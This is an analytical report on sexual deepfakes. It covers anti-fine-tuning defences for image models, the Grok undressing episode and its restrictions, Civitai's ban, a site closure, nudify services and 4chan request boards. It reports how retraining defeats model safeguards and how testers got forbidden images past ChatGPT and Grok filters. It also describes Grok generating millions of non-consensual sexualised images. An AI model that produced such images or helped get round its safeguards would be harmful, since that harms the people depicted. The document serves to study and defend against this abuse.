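Since fine-tuning can undo a filter, some researchers are trying to make models that are hard to fine-tune on particular subjects. They do this by changing a finished model's weights before release. An older approach, concept erasure, teaches a model to stop drawing something, but it often leaves traces that let the ability return quickly.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to remove those traces from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method alternates between training the model on ordinary pictures, so that it remains useful, and training it on unwanted pictures to minimise a combined score, L = L_max + β × L_noise. L_max is the model's usual error with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at those pictures. L_noise measures how far the model's internal activity differs from random noise, so lowering it scrambles the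 information the model still holds. β sets the weight of L_noise relative to L_max.

The researchers tested GIFT on 26 objects, 10 artists' styles and sexual images. For the sexual images, they used some of a set of 40 pictures to build the defence and the rest to attack it, and checked the model after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of retraining. A model treated with concept erasure soon produced explicit images again. An earlier defence against retraining withstood the attack but left the model poor at learning anything new. The model treated with GIFT produced noisy or failed pictures when asked for sexual content and could still learn harmless subjects.

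This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the researchers presented the sexual-content results mainly as sample pictures, not success rates. Their tests on artists' styles suggest that the resistance may weaken. The model blocked van Gogh's style completely until about step 600. It then began to reproduce pictures from the attacker's collection, but it still could not apply the style to a new subject. The researchers also caution that they protected against one subject at a time and that better attacks may defeat the method.

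Li and colleagues tested their own defence, PATRONUS, until it failed. PATRONUS changes two parts of the model. The decoder, which turns the model's compressed output into a finished picture, is trained to return a blank when that output is sexual. This works like a filter on finished images, but it is part of the model, so users cannot simply switch it off. The researchers then repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model and adjusted the weights so that the retraining would fail.

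Before retraining, the protected model produced sexual images for at most 3% of the prompts in each of the three collections, compared with 40% to 85% for the original. When retrained on 200 captioned pictures, one older defence failed after about two rounds and another after about ten. PATRONUS withstood up to 500 rounds and 2,000 pictures, after which it occasionally produced sexual images. The researchers describe this as 10 times the data and 25 times the computation that an attacker needed before. They acknowledge that no defence can stop someone with unlimited resources, who could discard the protected weights and train a new model.

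The 2,500 steps in one study and 500 rounds in the other cannot be compared directly because the researchers used different pictures and settings. Both amounts require little computing. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in 16 minutes on one graphics processor, and at that pace 2,500 steps would take about eight minutes. Stability AI trained version 2.1 for another 220,000 steps to correct an overly strict filter. In a weekend, an attacker could do far more fine-tuning than these defences have withstood, though GIFT might hold for longer than its developers tested it.

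Both teams also protected models whose original versions are still available, so an abuser could use those instead. The methods could reduce abuse only if a developer applied them to a new and better model before publishing it. None of the ten video developers reported doing anything similar. A defence that blocks retraining would also stop adults from adding sexual content for consensual use, and it could block lawful art or political satire.

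### What laboratory tests leave out about users

These experiments measure how much work it takes to restore an ability, but not how many people would do the work. Twelve attempts might be trivial for someone who enjoys experimenting but too many for someone acting on impulse. On a hosted service, the company can also see each attempt. If it closed an account after three attempts, a success rate of 22% per attempt would give the user about a 53% chance of succeeding before the ban, compared with 95% over twelve attempts. A weak filter can therefore be more effective when combined with monitoring than it appears when tested alone. Creţu and colleagues recognise this and call for tests of several defences together.

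The laboratory attacker works alone, but with open weights, a hobbyist who restores a model's ability to make sexual images can share the result with thousands of people. Raising the retraining required from two rounds to 500 makes no difference to someone who uses a finished variant or a nudify service. It may still reduce the number or quality of variants, or make them appear later after a model's release. None of the studies measured these effects.

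The tests also provide little evidence about the most harmful pictures. A deepfake harms its victim because other people recognise her, but raters judged whether an image was sexual, or whether it showed a child with glasses. Only the small test with particular children assessed likeness. A defence that made faces unrecognisable but still allowed nudity could prevent a good deal of abuse and fail most of these tests. Even if a model passes them by blocking nudity in 97% of attempts, a patient user may still be able to make a convincing picture of a classmate.

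Researchers could study the missing human behavior without using any sexual material. They could randomly give people with no technical training a filtered or an unfiltered model and ask them to make a picture of a harmless subject treated as forbidden, such as the Pokémon character. Some groups could also have access to ready-made variants of the model. The share who gave up in each group would give a direct estimate of how many casual users a filter stops, and how many it still stops once someone else has shared a way around it.

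## What happened when tools and sites were restricted or closed

Three events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how users respond when tools or material become harder to get, though nobody has run an experiment on withholding image generators. X restricted Grok's image editing, Civitai banned AI models of real people, and the largest deepfake pornography site closed. Researchers or journalists took counts before and after each event, but these are hard to interpret because other things changed at the same time and some of the abuse may have moved elsewhere.

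### How Grok's output grew

The Grok episode began in late December 2025, when xAI made its tool easier to use by letting X users alter pictures with a short written request. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph, and Grok would post the altered version publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

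These totals include harmless pictures, so several groups estimated how many were sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models, one to find women and one to classify pictures as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini model to look for people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, counted Grok's posts for 24 hours.

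| Count by | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 11 days from 29 December | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Oh | One day's posts | 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |

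Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and it counted anyone in swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000. In a random sample of that size, the sampling error would rarely exceed one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and scaled this up to about 23,000, but given sampling error alone, the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

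CCDH's definition also ignored consent, so not all of its three million images are NCII. Some users asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves, and others asked for pictures of people who do not exist. A separate sample suggests that these requests were a minority. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin had collected about 500 posts addressed to Grok, nearly three quarters of which requested non-consensual images of real women or minors. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok were under another person's original post, though those replies included questions as well as requests for pictures.

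Oh's hourly count is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour. The nine-day total of 4.4 million averages about 20,000 an hour, so Oh probably saw only some of the posts. Oh also found an average of 79 new images an hour on the other five leading websites for AI undressing. This comparison understates the other sites' output, because nudify services usually deliver pictures to customers privately.

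Even so, the increase was large by any of these measures. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexual, the lower estimate of 1.8 million afterwards would be nearly six times as many. Nudify services had existed for years, so a determined user did not need Grok. Many of the people who joined in were probably casual users who found a free tool on a site they already visited. The 20,000 images Bouchaud collected came from 8,500 people, or about 2.4 images each, although the true average must be higher because the collection was incomplete. Musk's publicity may have mattered as much as the convenience, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

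### What the restrictions changed on X

X promised action against illegal content on 4 January, according to CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis of requests to Grok. On 8 January (the 9th in some accounts), it began letting only paying users create images through Grok's account. These users could still undress people in images, and anyone could do the same on Grok's own website without paying or logging in.

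On 14 January X announced a stricter limit, under which Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, that X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where such pictures are illegal.

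AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the group's earlier measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. The group took this as a sign that X had introduced safeguards. But X announced its block on 14 January, so the block can explain the whole drop only if X had switched it on earlier. The paywall may also have lowered the share by changing who used Grok. People who had joined in for a joke had little reason to subscribe, and existing subscribers may have used Grok mostly for other things.

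The number of sexualised images depends on the total number of images as well as the sexual share, and both were changing. At the peak, Grok posted about 490,000 images a day. If 53% showed people in minimal attire, that was about 260,000 a day. A fall in the share to 10% would cut this by 81%, to 49,000, if the total stayed the same. If the total also halved, the cut would be 91%, to 24,500. Conger and colleagues wrote that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images but gave no figure, so the reduction in sexualised images on X was probably more than 81%.

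Part of the decline might have happened without the limits. The craze was two weeks old by then and some users would have lost interest, while the publicity, the government investigations and the first national blocks of Grok may have worried others. A country where X applied the limits later could have served as a comparison group, but X applied the most important ones everywhere at once.

The restrictions also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Only the bikini counts as minimal attire, but a person who never agreed to be altered may be distressed by either kind of picture. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the changes stopped only some of the more obvious requests.

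### Where Grok's users could go

The January limits on Grok on X did not cover its separate app and website, which were the easiest alternative. They made far more explicit images than the X account did, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, five days after X announced its block, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

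This figure is a share, not a total, so it cannot show whether people moved from X to the website. The website may have had just as many sexual images in December, when fewer people were looking. A sexual image in a conversation also does not necessarily show a real person. If some users did move, there could have been fewer images overall but more explicit ones, which would look like a clear improvement in a simple count.

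Users who moved to the website also lost the public audience that had been part of Grok's appeal on X. On X, the altered picture appeared in public, often in reply to the woman who had posted the original, and other users could see it and add their own requests. CIR collected more than 1,600 requests made in a single hour on 7 January and found that many of those about men were meant to ridicule rather than arouse. Someone who wants to humiliate a stranger publicly can make a picture elsewhere and post it, but that takes more effort and puts the user's own name on the post. Displacement was probably smaller for this kind of abuse than for private use, but nobody tracked the users to check.

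Other tools were also easy to access. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes much further than Grok, and that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it.

### Grok after January

Later checks found that abuse continued, apparently on a smaller scale. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* found dozens of sexualised images of real women that people posted to X over about a month in spring 2026. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexual material, some of which showed celebrities and at least one politician without their consent. The material became unavailable after WIRED asked the companies about it.

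These dozens can't be compared with January's thousands an hour to calculate a reduction, because Oh tried to count everything in one day, whereas the journalists looked until they had enough examples for a story. WIRED also noted that Grok does not seem to make users' creations public by default, so its examples were probably a small part of what people made. Still, in January the images were so common that ordinary users kept coming across them, and nobody reported anything similar on X in June. Social Media Today concluded that month that the restrictions had reduced the number of images but not stopped them. That fits the evidence for X, but little can be concluded from it about private use of the app.

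In November, when Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, X said it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections, which were designed to refuse any request for explicit images of real people. Harrison Dupré (2026) points out in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the companies took weeks to get the situation under control. The European Commission was still investigating in early December, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. By then, nobody had published a new count comparable with January's.

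Two weeks passed between Musk's post and the block. By the lower estimate, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women on each of the first nine days. A company that hosts its own model can fix a problem quickly, but only if somebody notices it and decides to act. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Even a simple filter could have helped, since CIR found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording.

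CIR argues that the paywall at least made abuse riskier for users, because a subscriber who has given billing details is easier to trace and cannot easily open another account after a ban. xAI reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse. But according to Harrison Dupré, the clearinghouse says xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of the company's reports useless.

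Other hosted generators had filters before the Grok episode, and people abused them far less visibly. CIR names ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana as examples. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that testers at the security company Mindgard had still obtained forbidden images from both ChatGPT and Grok. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in abuse, because Grok posted its images publicly while most other generators return them privately. But it suggests that a filter can prevent widespread abuse by people who would give up after one try, even if a professional tester can get past it.

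### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai contributed to abuse through a searchable library, and never ran anything like Grok's public reply feature. Many of the models and add-ons in the library reproduced a particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 (15%) were flagged as reproducing a real person.

The library had grown quickly after another developer released a better open model. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that the number of deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face rose drastically in August 2024, the month the Flux image models came out. They think the main reason was that users could now fine-tune a model cheaply, since 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai were small add-ons that make this possible. The deepfake models overwhelmingly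 depicted women, not all of them famous.

The number rose even though Stable Diffusion had been public for two years, which suggests that a late release can still carry marginal risk. Some of the models may have been new versions of ones already made for Stable Diffusion, and the count covers models rather than pictures or victims. But an improved generator evidently gave people a reason to produce more tools for abuse, even though the older ones still worked.

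In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. The technology news site 404 Media called this a "major blow" to makers of sexual deepfakes, in a headline that Ding and colleagues cite. Later that year, around 5,000 of the models had reappeared on Hugging Face. If all of these were among the 33,804 models in the earlier survey, about 15% of the surveyed models were again available where outsiders could find them.

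The other 85% of models may still have been in use after the ban, because people who had already downloaded them could keep using them and share them privately. The re-uploaded models may also have been the most popular ones and accounted for much more than 15% of use. Hugging Face prohibits sexual material made without consent, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* notes that the company has to rely on reports and moderation to enforce this across a very large site.

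The ban probably mattered most to newcomers. In June 2025, someone looking for a model of a particular actress could no longer find one by searching her name on Civitai. People with some experience could still make their own, as they already had to for a classmate or colleague whom nobody else had modelled. No one has measured how many newcomers gave up.

Even if someone had counted the images made before and after the ban, the count could not have isolated the ban's effect, because Civitai also stopped taking card payments that month. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai's 23 May notice as an example of a site turning to cryptocurrency after payment companies withdrew. Paying in cryptocurrency is an obstacle for casual users, so the switch would have reduced activity on the site even if Civitai had not changed its rules.

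### The closure of the largest deepfake site

Two other events that spring were evaluated more rigorously. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. The president had already indicated he would sign it. On 5 May the largest site for deepfake pornography shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. The site had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018.

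Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites where people share or request sexual deepfakes. They counted new posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025. On two of the sites, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. They treated the vote and the closure as a single event because the two were a week apart.

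The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the event. Comparing only the weeks before and after could have been misleading, because activity on these sites might already have been growing. Each site also had sections for ordinary pornography, which the law and the closure should have affected much less. Suppose that, before the event, the number of posts in the deepfake section rose and fell like a blend of 60% of one ordinary section and 40% of another. If the deepfake section rises above that blend after the event, the gap is the estimated effect.

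The expected number of posts in week *t* is Ŷₜ = Σ wⱼYⱼₜ, where Yⱼₜ is the number of posts in ordinary section *j* and wⱼ is that section's weight in the blend. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Software chooses the weights that best reproduce the deepfake section's post counts before the event.

A gap could also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the event had targeted it. They ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its blend after the event, relative to how far it had departed before. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.02 with 50 sections and 0.10 with 10.

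| Site and section | Counted each week | Average gap after the event | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum, request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
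| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The largest gap was on the anonymous forum's request board, where people ask others to find or make sexual images. The extra 3,294 posts a week equal about a third of the board's average weekly total. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 posts that had started a discussion, and 86.1% were requests for sexual fakes. The p-value of 0.10 is the lowest the test could give with only ten boards to compare, though it would normally count as weak evidence.

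This result is harder to interpret because an incident took the forum offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted on 28 April, three days after it returned. Both the request board and its blend recovered to their earlier trend by about 19 May. But the board, which had been below its blend before the outage, overtook it after the vote and continued to rise. People catching up on requests after the outage could explain a brief surge, but not one that lasted into September.

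On Site A, a large forum, the gap of 737 posts a week is about half the deepfake section's usual total. But the increase began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and before the largest site closed, so the closure did not start it. A deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell on 16 March, and users may also have been anticipating the American law. When the researchers moved the start of the event back to that date, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts.

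Results from Site B were mixed. The number of posts labelled "AI-generated" dipped slightly and then rose sharply from mid-June, more than a month after the closure. The number labelled "Fakes" showed no clear change, and the fall in "Celebrities" was small enough to be due to chance. Users choose these labels themselves, so some may have started labelling the same kind of picture differently. The "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of people who do not exist.

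### Displacement or growth

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. The claim that activity was not suppressed is well supported, at least for these three sites, since none had a significant fall in deepfake activity over the following five months. The claim that it moved is less certain, because the researchers counted posts and did not follow people from one site to another.

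The study's figures suggest that migration cannot fully explain the increase. Only 1,880 people had ever posted pictures or videos on the closed site, while Site A alone gained about 111 extra contributors a week for 23 weeks, or some 2,560 in total. Even if every contributor to the closed site had moved to Site A, hundreds of the extra contributors would be unaccounted for. However, some of the 2,560 may be the same people returning after a break, and others may have only watched on the closed site before they began to post.

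Improving tools are another likely cause. The method assumes that, without the event, deepfake sections would have kept growing in step with ordinary pornography. But better generators make deepfakes easier to produce and don't affect a section where people share old magazine photographs. The gap would therefore have widened somewhat in 2025 even if the closed site had stayed open and Congress had not acted. Better tools explain the early rise on Site A and the late one on Site B at least as well as a reaction to the closure does.

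The study also could not measure the full effect of the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove images when victims report them. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for this, and the study's data end in September 2025. The researchers saw no sign that any of the three sites was removing images because of the Act. Enforcement might have produced a different result, particularly on Site B, which already seemed to comply with other removal requests. The Act would be harder to enforce against Site A, which appears to operate from Belize and offers no way to ask for removal.

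These events are limited evidence about withholding generators, mainly because neither took away anyone's ability to make an image. The closure removed a site for sharing pictures, and users could find several similar sites by searching. The result resembles the blocking of The Pirate Bay, whose users moved to other piracy sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro draw a parallel with American laws against sex trafficking in 2018, when two large advertising sites closed and within months there were more advertisements and more visitors to sites abroad. A generator is as easy to replace only if someone else offers one that is about as good and as convenient. When X restricted Grok, users lost a free generator and an instant audience, and no other service combined the two on that scale.

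Closing one large site also leaves many small ones. In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). Fifty members, 46 of them women, were shown in or associated with such material. The researchers concluded that most of the harm now comes from small sites, often based offshore. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. For 26 members, the search engine still listed pages from sites that had been taken down, so anyone who looked up their names could learn that the pictures might exist.

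## Who makes these images, and with which tools

The people who post on deepfake sites are only some of those who make sexual deepfakes, and many makers have never downloaded a model. Withholding a generator affects only people who would have used it, either directly or through a service built on it. The effect of withholding it therefore depends on who makes the images and where they get their tools.

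### From the developer to the nudify service

In 2025, Ding and Suresh published an early map of the supply chain for sexual deepfakes. A year later, Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to extend the map to 11 kinds of technology. People use some of these to create the images and others to share them, find tools, keep a site online or take payments.

The developer of a general model has a choice to make at some links in the chain but not at others.

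| Link in the chain | What it provides | What the model's developer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples of faces and bodies | Which images to remove |
| General model | The ability to draw people | Whether to publish the weights, and with which abilities |
| Sharing sites | Altered models and add-ons | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Nudify services and bots | An easy way to use an altered model | Whether to accept the operator as a customer, if the model is hosted |
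| Search engines, advertising and app stores | Customers | Nothing, unless the company also runs one of these |
| Hosting and payment companies | A working website and an income | Nothing, with the same exception |

Google withheld Imagen in 2022, but an audit that Ding and colleagues cite found that customers could sign in to 53 of 85 nudify sites with a Google account. Google could block those sign-ins without changing its policy on image generators.

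The older face-swapping and undressing programs do not use the general models. Independent programmers built these programs and, as Ding and Suresh point out, trained them on far smaller datasets. Filters on written prompts do not help, because the user supplies only a photograph. Withholding a large developer's next generator does not affect these programs either.

It is unclear how many nudify services use such programs and how many use altered versions of general models. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* says general-purpose models made it easy, from 2023, to target any woman using a single photograph. But Ding and colleagues know of no study that traces nudify services to the models behind them, even though this is the link that matters most to unskilled users.

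### Downloadable models of real people

Sharing sites are easier to study because their catalogues are public. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a label that almost always meant a realistic likeness of a real person. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads per model.

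The researchers then examined by hand 15,349 of the more widely used variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, judging from each one's name and description whether it depicted a real person. They found 2,083 that did, and 96% of these depicted women. The often-quoted 96% comes from this smaller set, but the larger one looks similar, with 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicting women.

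These figures don't measure how many people made sexual images. A model of an actress's face can also produce a harmless portrait, and one person may download dozens of models. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. Download counts could also understate the number of sexual images, because one downloaded model can produce any number of them.

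Users contributed unevenly. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 models. Half of them had uploaded one each, or 4% of the total, while a single user had uploaded 975. A site could remove a good deal of material by banning its most active uploaders.

The library included some people who were barely famous, such as one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, but not most private individuals. Anyone targeting a classmate had to train a new model or find a tool that worked from one photograph.

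### What nudify services charge, and how many people visit

Nudify services are tools of that second kind. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 popular sites in July 2024. They recorded what each site advertised but did not test the sites, because they thought it unethical to upload anyone's photograph. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and nine offered to show the person in a sexual act. Half said users needed the consent of the person in the picture, but none checked.

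Nineteen of the sites made the images automatically and charged an average of 31 cents per image on their cheapest paid plans, with a range from 6 cents to $1. The remaining site employed people to make the images with AI tools and charged $20 each, about 65 times as much, so automation has removed most of the cost of hiring someone with the necessary skill.

Five of the 20 sites also sold access to their software so that other sites could offer it under their own names. Many websites may therefore depend on a few models, and there are probably fewer operators than sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online harms, examined 28 of the busier sites in 2026 and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator.

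Estimates of traffic are large but hard to compare:

| | Graphika | ISD |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2023 | December 2025 to March 2026 |
| Services counted | 34 | 181 |
| Unique visitors a month | More than 24 million | 40.1 million |
| Average per service | About 700,000 | About 220,000 |

The newer total comes from ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). It is two thirds higher than Graphika's, but it covers more than five times as many services, including face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards. Some visitors to those editors only wanted to edit ordinary photographs. The total also counts someone who visits three sites as three people, and many visitors presumably leave without making anything.

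Both totals also exclude a lot of use. ISD counted only websites that an ordinary search could find, and separately identified at least 36 nudify bots on Telegram. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people. Together they had been downloaded 705 million times, though some probably had other functions too. The services clearly have a mass audience, but the number of people who have used one to make a sexual image could be far below 40 million a month.

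According to ISD, 52% of visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went directly to the address, many of whom had probably visited before. Another 25% came from search engines and 16% from links on other websites. Hiding the sites from search results would mainly affect newcomers, and withholding a new model would not block any of these routes.

### A board where people asked others to make the images

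Some people ask a stranger to make the image instead of using a nudify service. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, published in June 2026, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users posted such requests. The researchers collected 3,661 discussions from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Using software to sort the pictures and videos, they identified 24,105 sexual fakes, of which 8,203 were videos.

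The software classified 56% of the fakes as showing private individuals. It counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, and it classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. The researchers compare the 56% with 4.7% in earlier studies and conclude that abuse has shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. The shift is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it, because a main source of the earlier figures was a marketplace that allowed only celebrities.

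The requests are better evidence of what users wanted. The researchers counted 16,876 requests, 75% of which targeted private individuals. Many included an ordinary photograph of the person, and some makers asked requesters who she was and how they knew her.

The researchers ran a commercial detector on the fakes to identify the generators used. The leading ones were all open-weight models. Stable Diffusion and SDXL produced 42.4% of the images, followed by Flux with 15.3%. Alibaba's Wan produced 66.5% of the videos, and the next most common video model, HunyuanVideo, produced 7.3%. The detector could not identify the source of 2,363 photographs in which only the clothing had been altered, so the figures leave out the kind of picture that nudify services typically sell.

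Private individuals appeared in 60% of the videos and 53% of the images. The researchers think this is because Wan can animate a single photograph, whereas many of the image models relied on add-ons for particular celebrities. SDXL, which has many such add-ons, produced 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of the others.

The shares also suggest that one developer's restraint might have mattered more for video than for images. By 2026 image makers had several good models to choose from, so losing any one would have made little difference to them. Video makers depended heavily on Wan. If Alibaba had kept Wan to itself, they could have switched to HunyuanVideo, but their strong preference for Wan suggests that the alternatives were worse or less convenient. Withholding Wan might have meant fewer or less realistic videos for a time.

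### How a few makers serve many requesters

The work of altering a model did not stop people on the request board from seeking deepfakes, because they needed only a photograph and a sentence to make a request. One person with an altered model was enough to serve hundreds of people who couldn't run one themselves.

The researchers identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five fakes. Together they posted 4,981, or 21% of the total, and the busiest posted 780 in under six weeks. It is less clear who made the other 79%, because 91% of posts on the board were anonymous. A few other prolific makers could have produced those fakes, or many people could have made one or two each. The researchers concluded that a small group sustained the board, but this is well supported for only about a fifth of the material.

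Makers also increased demand. Requests surged whenever the busiest maker started a new discussion, and some makers advertised menus of effects. Others used free work to attract paying customers. People can also buy such work on ordinary freelance sites. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on one such site, although many were aimed at sellers of adult content and may have involved consenting or fictional people.

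Skill was still scarce, however. The researchers could match only 23% of requests to a finished image. The true share is probably higher, because their face-matching software would have missed some replies, but many people who asked for a fake evidently did not get one there. If a new model is harder to alter or slower to run, makers may answer fewer requests, which can protect some people even though requesters do none of the work themselves. That protection is weak as long as someone whose request goes unanswered can buy a fake elsewhere for 31 cents.

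The number of makers can also grow. Seventeen of the 61 named makers gave others technical advice. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 comments from another 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025. Of the cases in which a user began making images, they linked 56.3% to people who taught others. The teaching may not have caused these users to start, since someone who has already decided to make images is likely to look for lessons. Only about 4% of the 4chan comments came from named users, so the researchers could not follow most 4chan users' progress.

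4chan and Reddit served different users. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,049 mentions of the most popular altered model on 4chan but only 18 on Reddit, where people more often promoted commercial nudify services. ISD saw a similar division between 4chan and X. Links on 4chan led mostly to open models and guides, while on X it found 5,745 links to commercial services. Withholding open weights would directly affect people who use open models, but it would affect customers of commercial services only if those services depended on the weights.

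The request board closed in May 2026, after the researchers had collected their data. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that discussion of AI image-making then grew on the forum's technology board, peaking in early August. Much of it was harmless, but some users said they wanted to make sexual images themselves. The analysts could not tell how many of these users had previously relied on others to make the images, or how many succeeded in making their own. If some had relied on others, the board's closure gave them a reason to learn.

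### School pupils

One would most expect to find casual makers in schools. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports since 2023 that pupils at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries used nudify tools on classmates, with at least 600 victims. That averages about seven victims per school, though one North American case involved more than 60. These figures cover only incidents that became public, so the real number is certainly higher.

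Pupils target teachers as well as one another. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a growing number of underage offenders. In one case, a teacher found sexual deepfakes of herself on a pupil's phone. In another, a pupil set up a false social media account in a teacher's name and posted fakes made from her wedding photographs. The tools in these reports are mostly apps and automated Telegram bots.

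*Deepfakes on Demand* cites a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of such an image. We can't estimate from these figures how many people make the images, because many pupils may hear about a picture made by one person, and a pupil who made pictures but showed nobody would not appear in either survey.

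The same problem affects the ten-country survey of victims in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because one maker may have many victims and many victims never find out. To estimate the share of casual makers, a survey would have to ask people anonymously whether they had made an image, with which tool, how many times, and what they would have done if the tool had refused.

Evidence about motives comes mainly from forums. ISD analysed 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms and found people who wanted sexual gratification, revenge, money or the admiration of other users. Some asked for fakes of a girlfriend, a former partner or a relative. One wanted pictures of a teacher to endanger her job. People who discuss this in public are unlikely to be typical of pupils who try an app once. Someone seeking revenge also has more reason than a curious pupil to try to get round an obstacle.

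### Persistence without skill

The field studies support the worked example's assumption that a few people produce much more than the rest. But they mostly count models, posts, visits or victims rather than the people who make the images, so they don't support the example's split between casual and determined users, or any other split.

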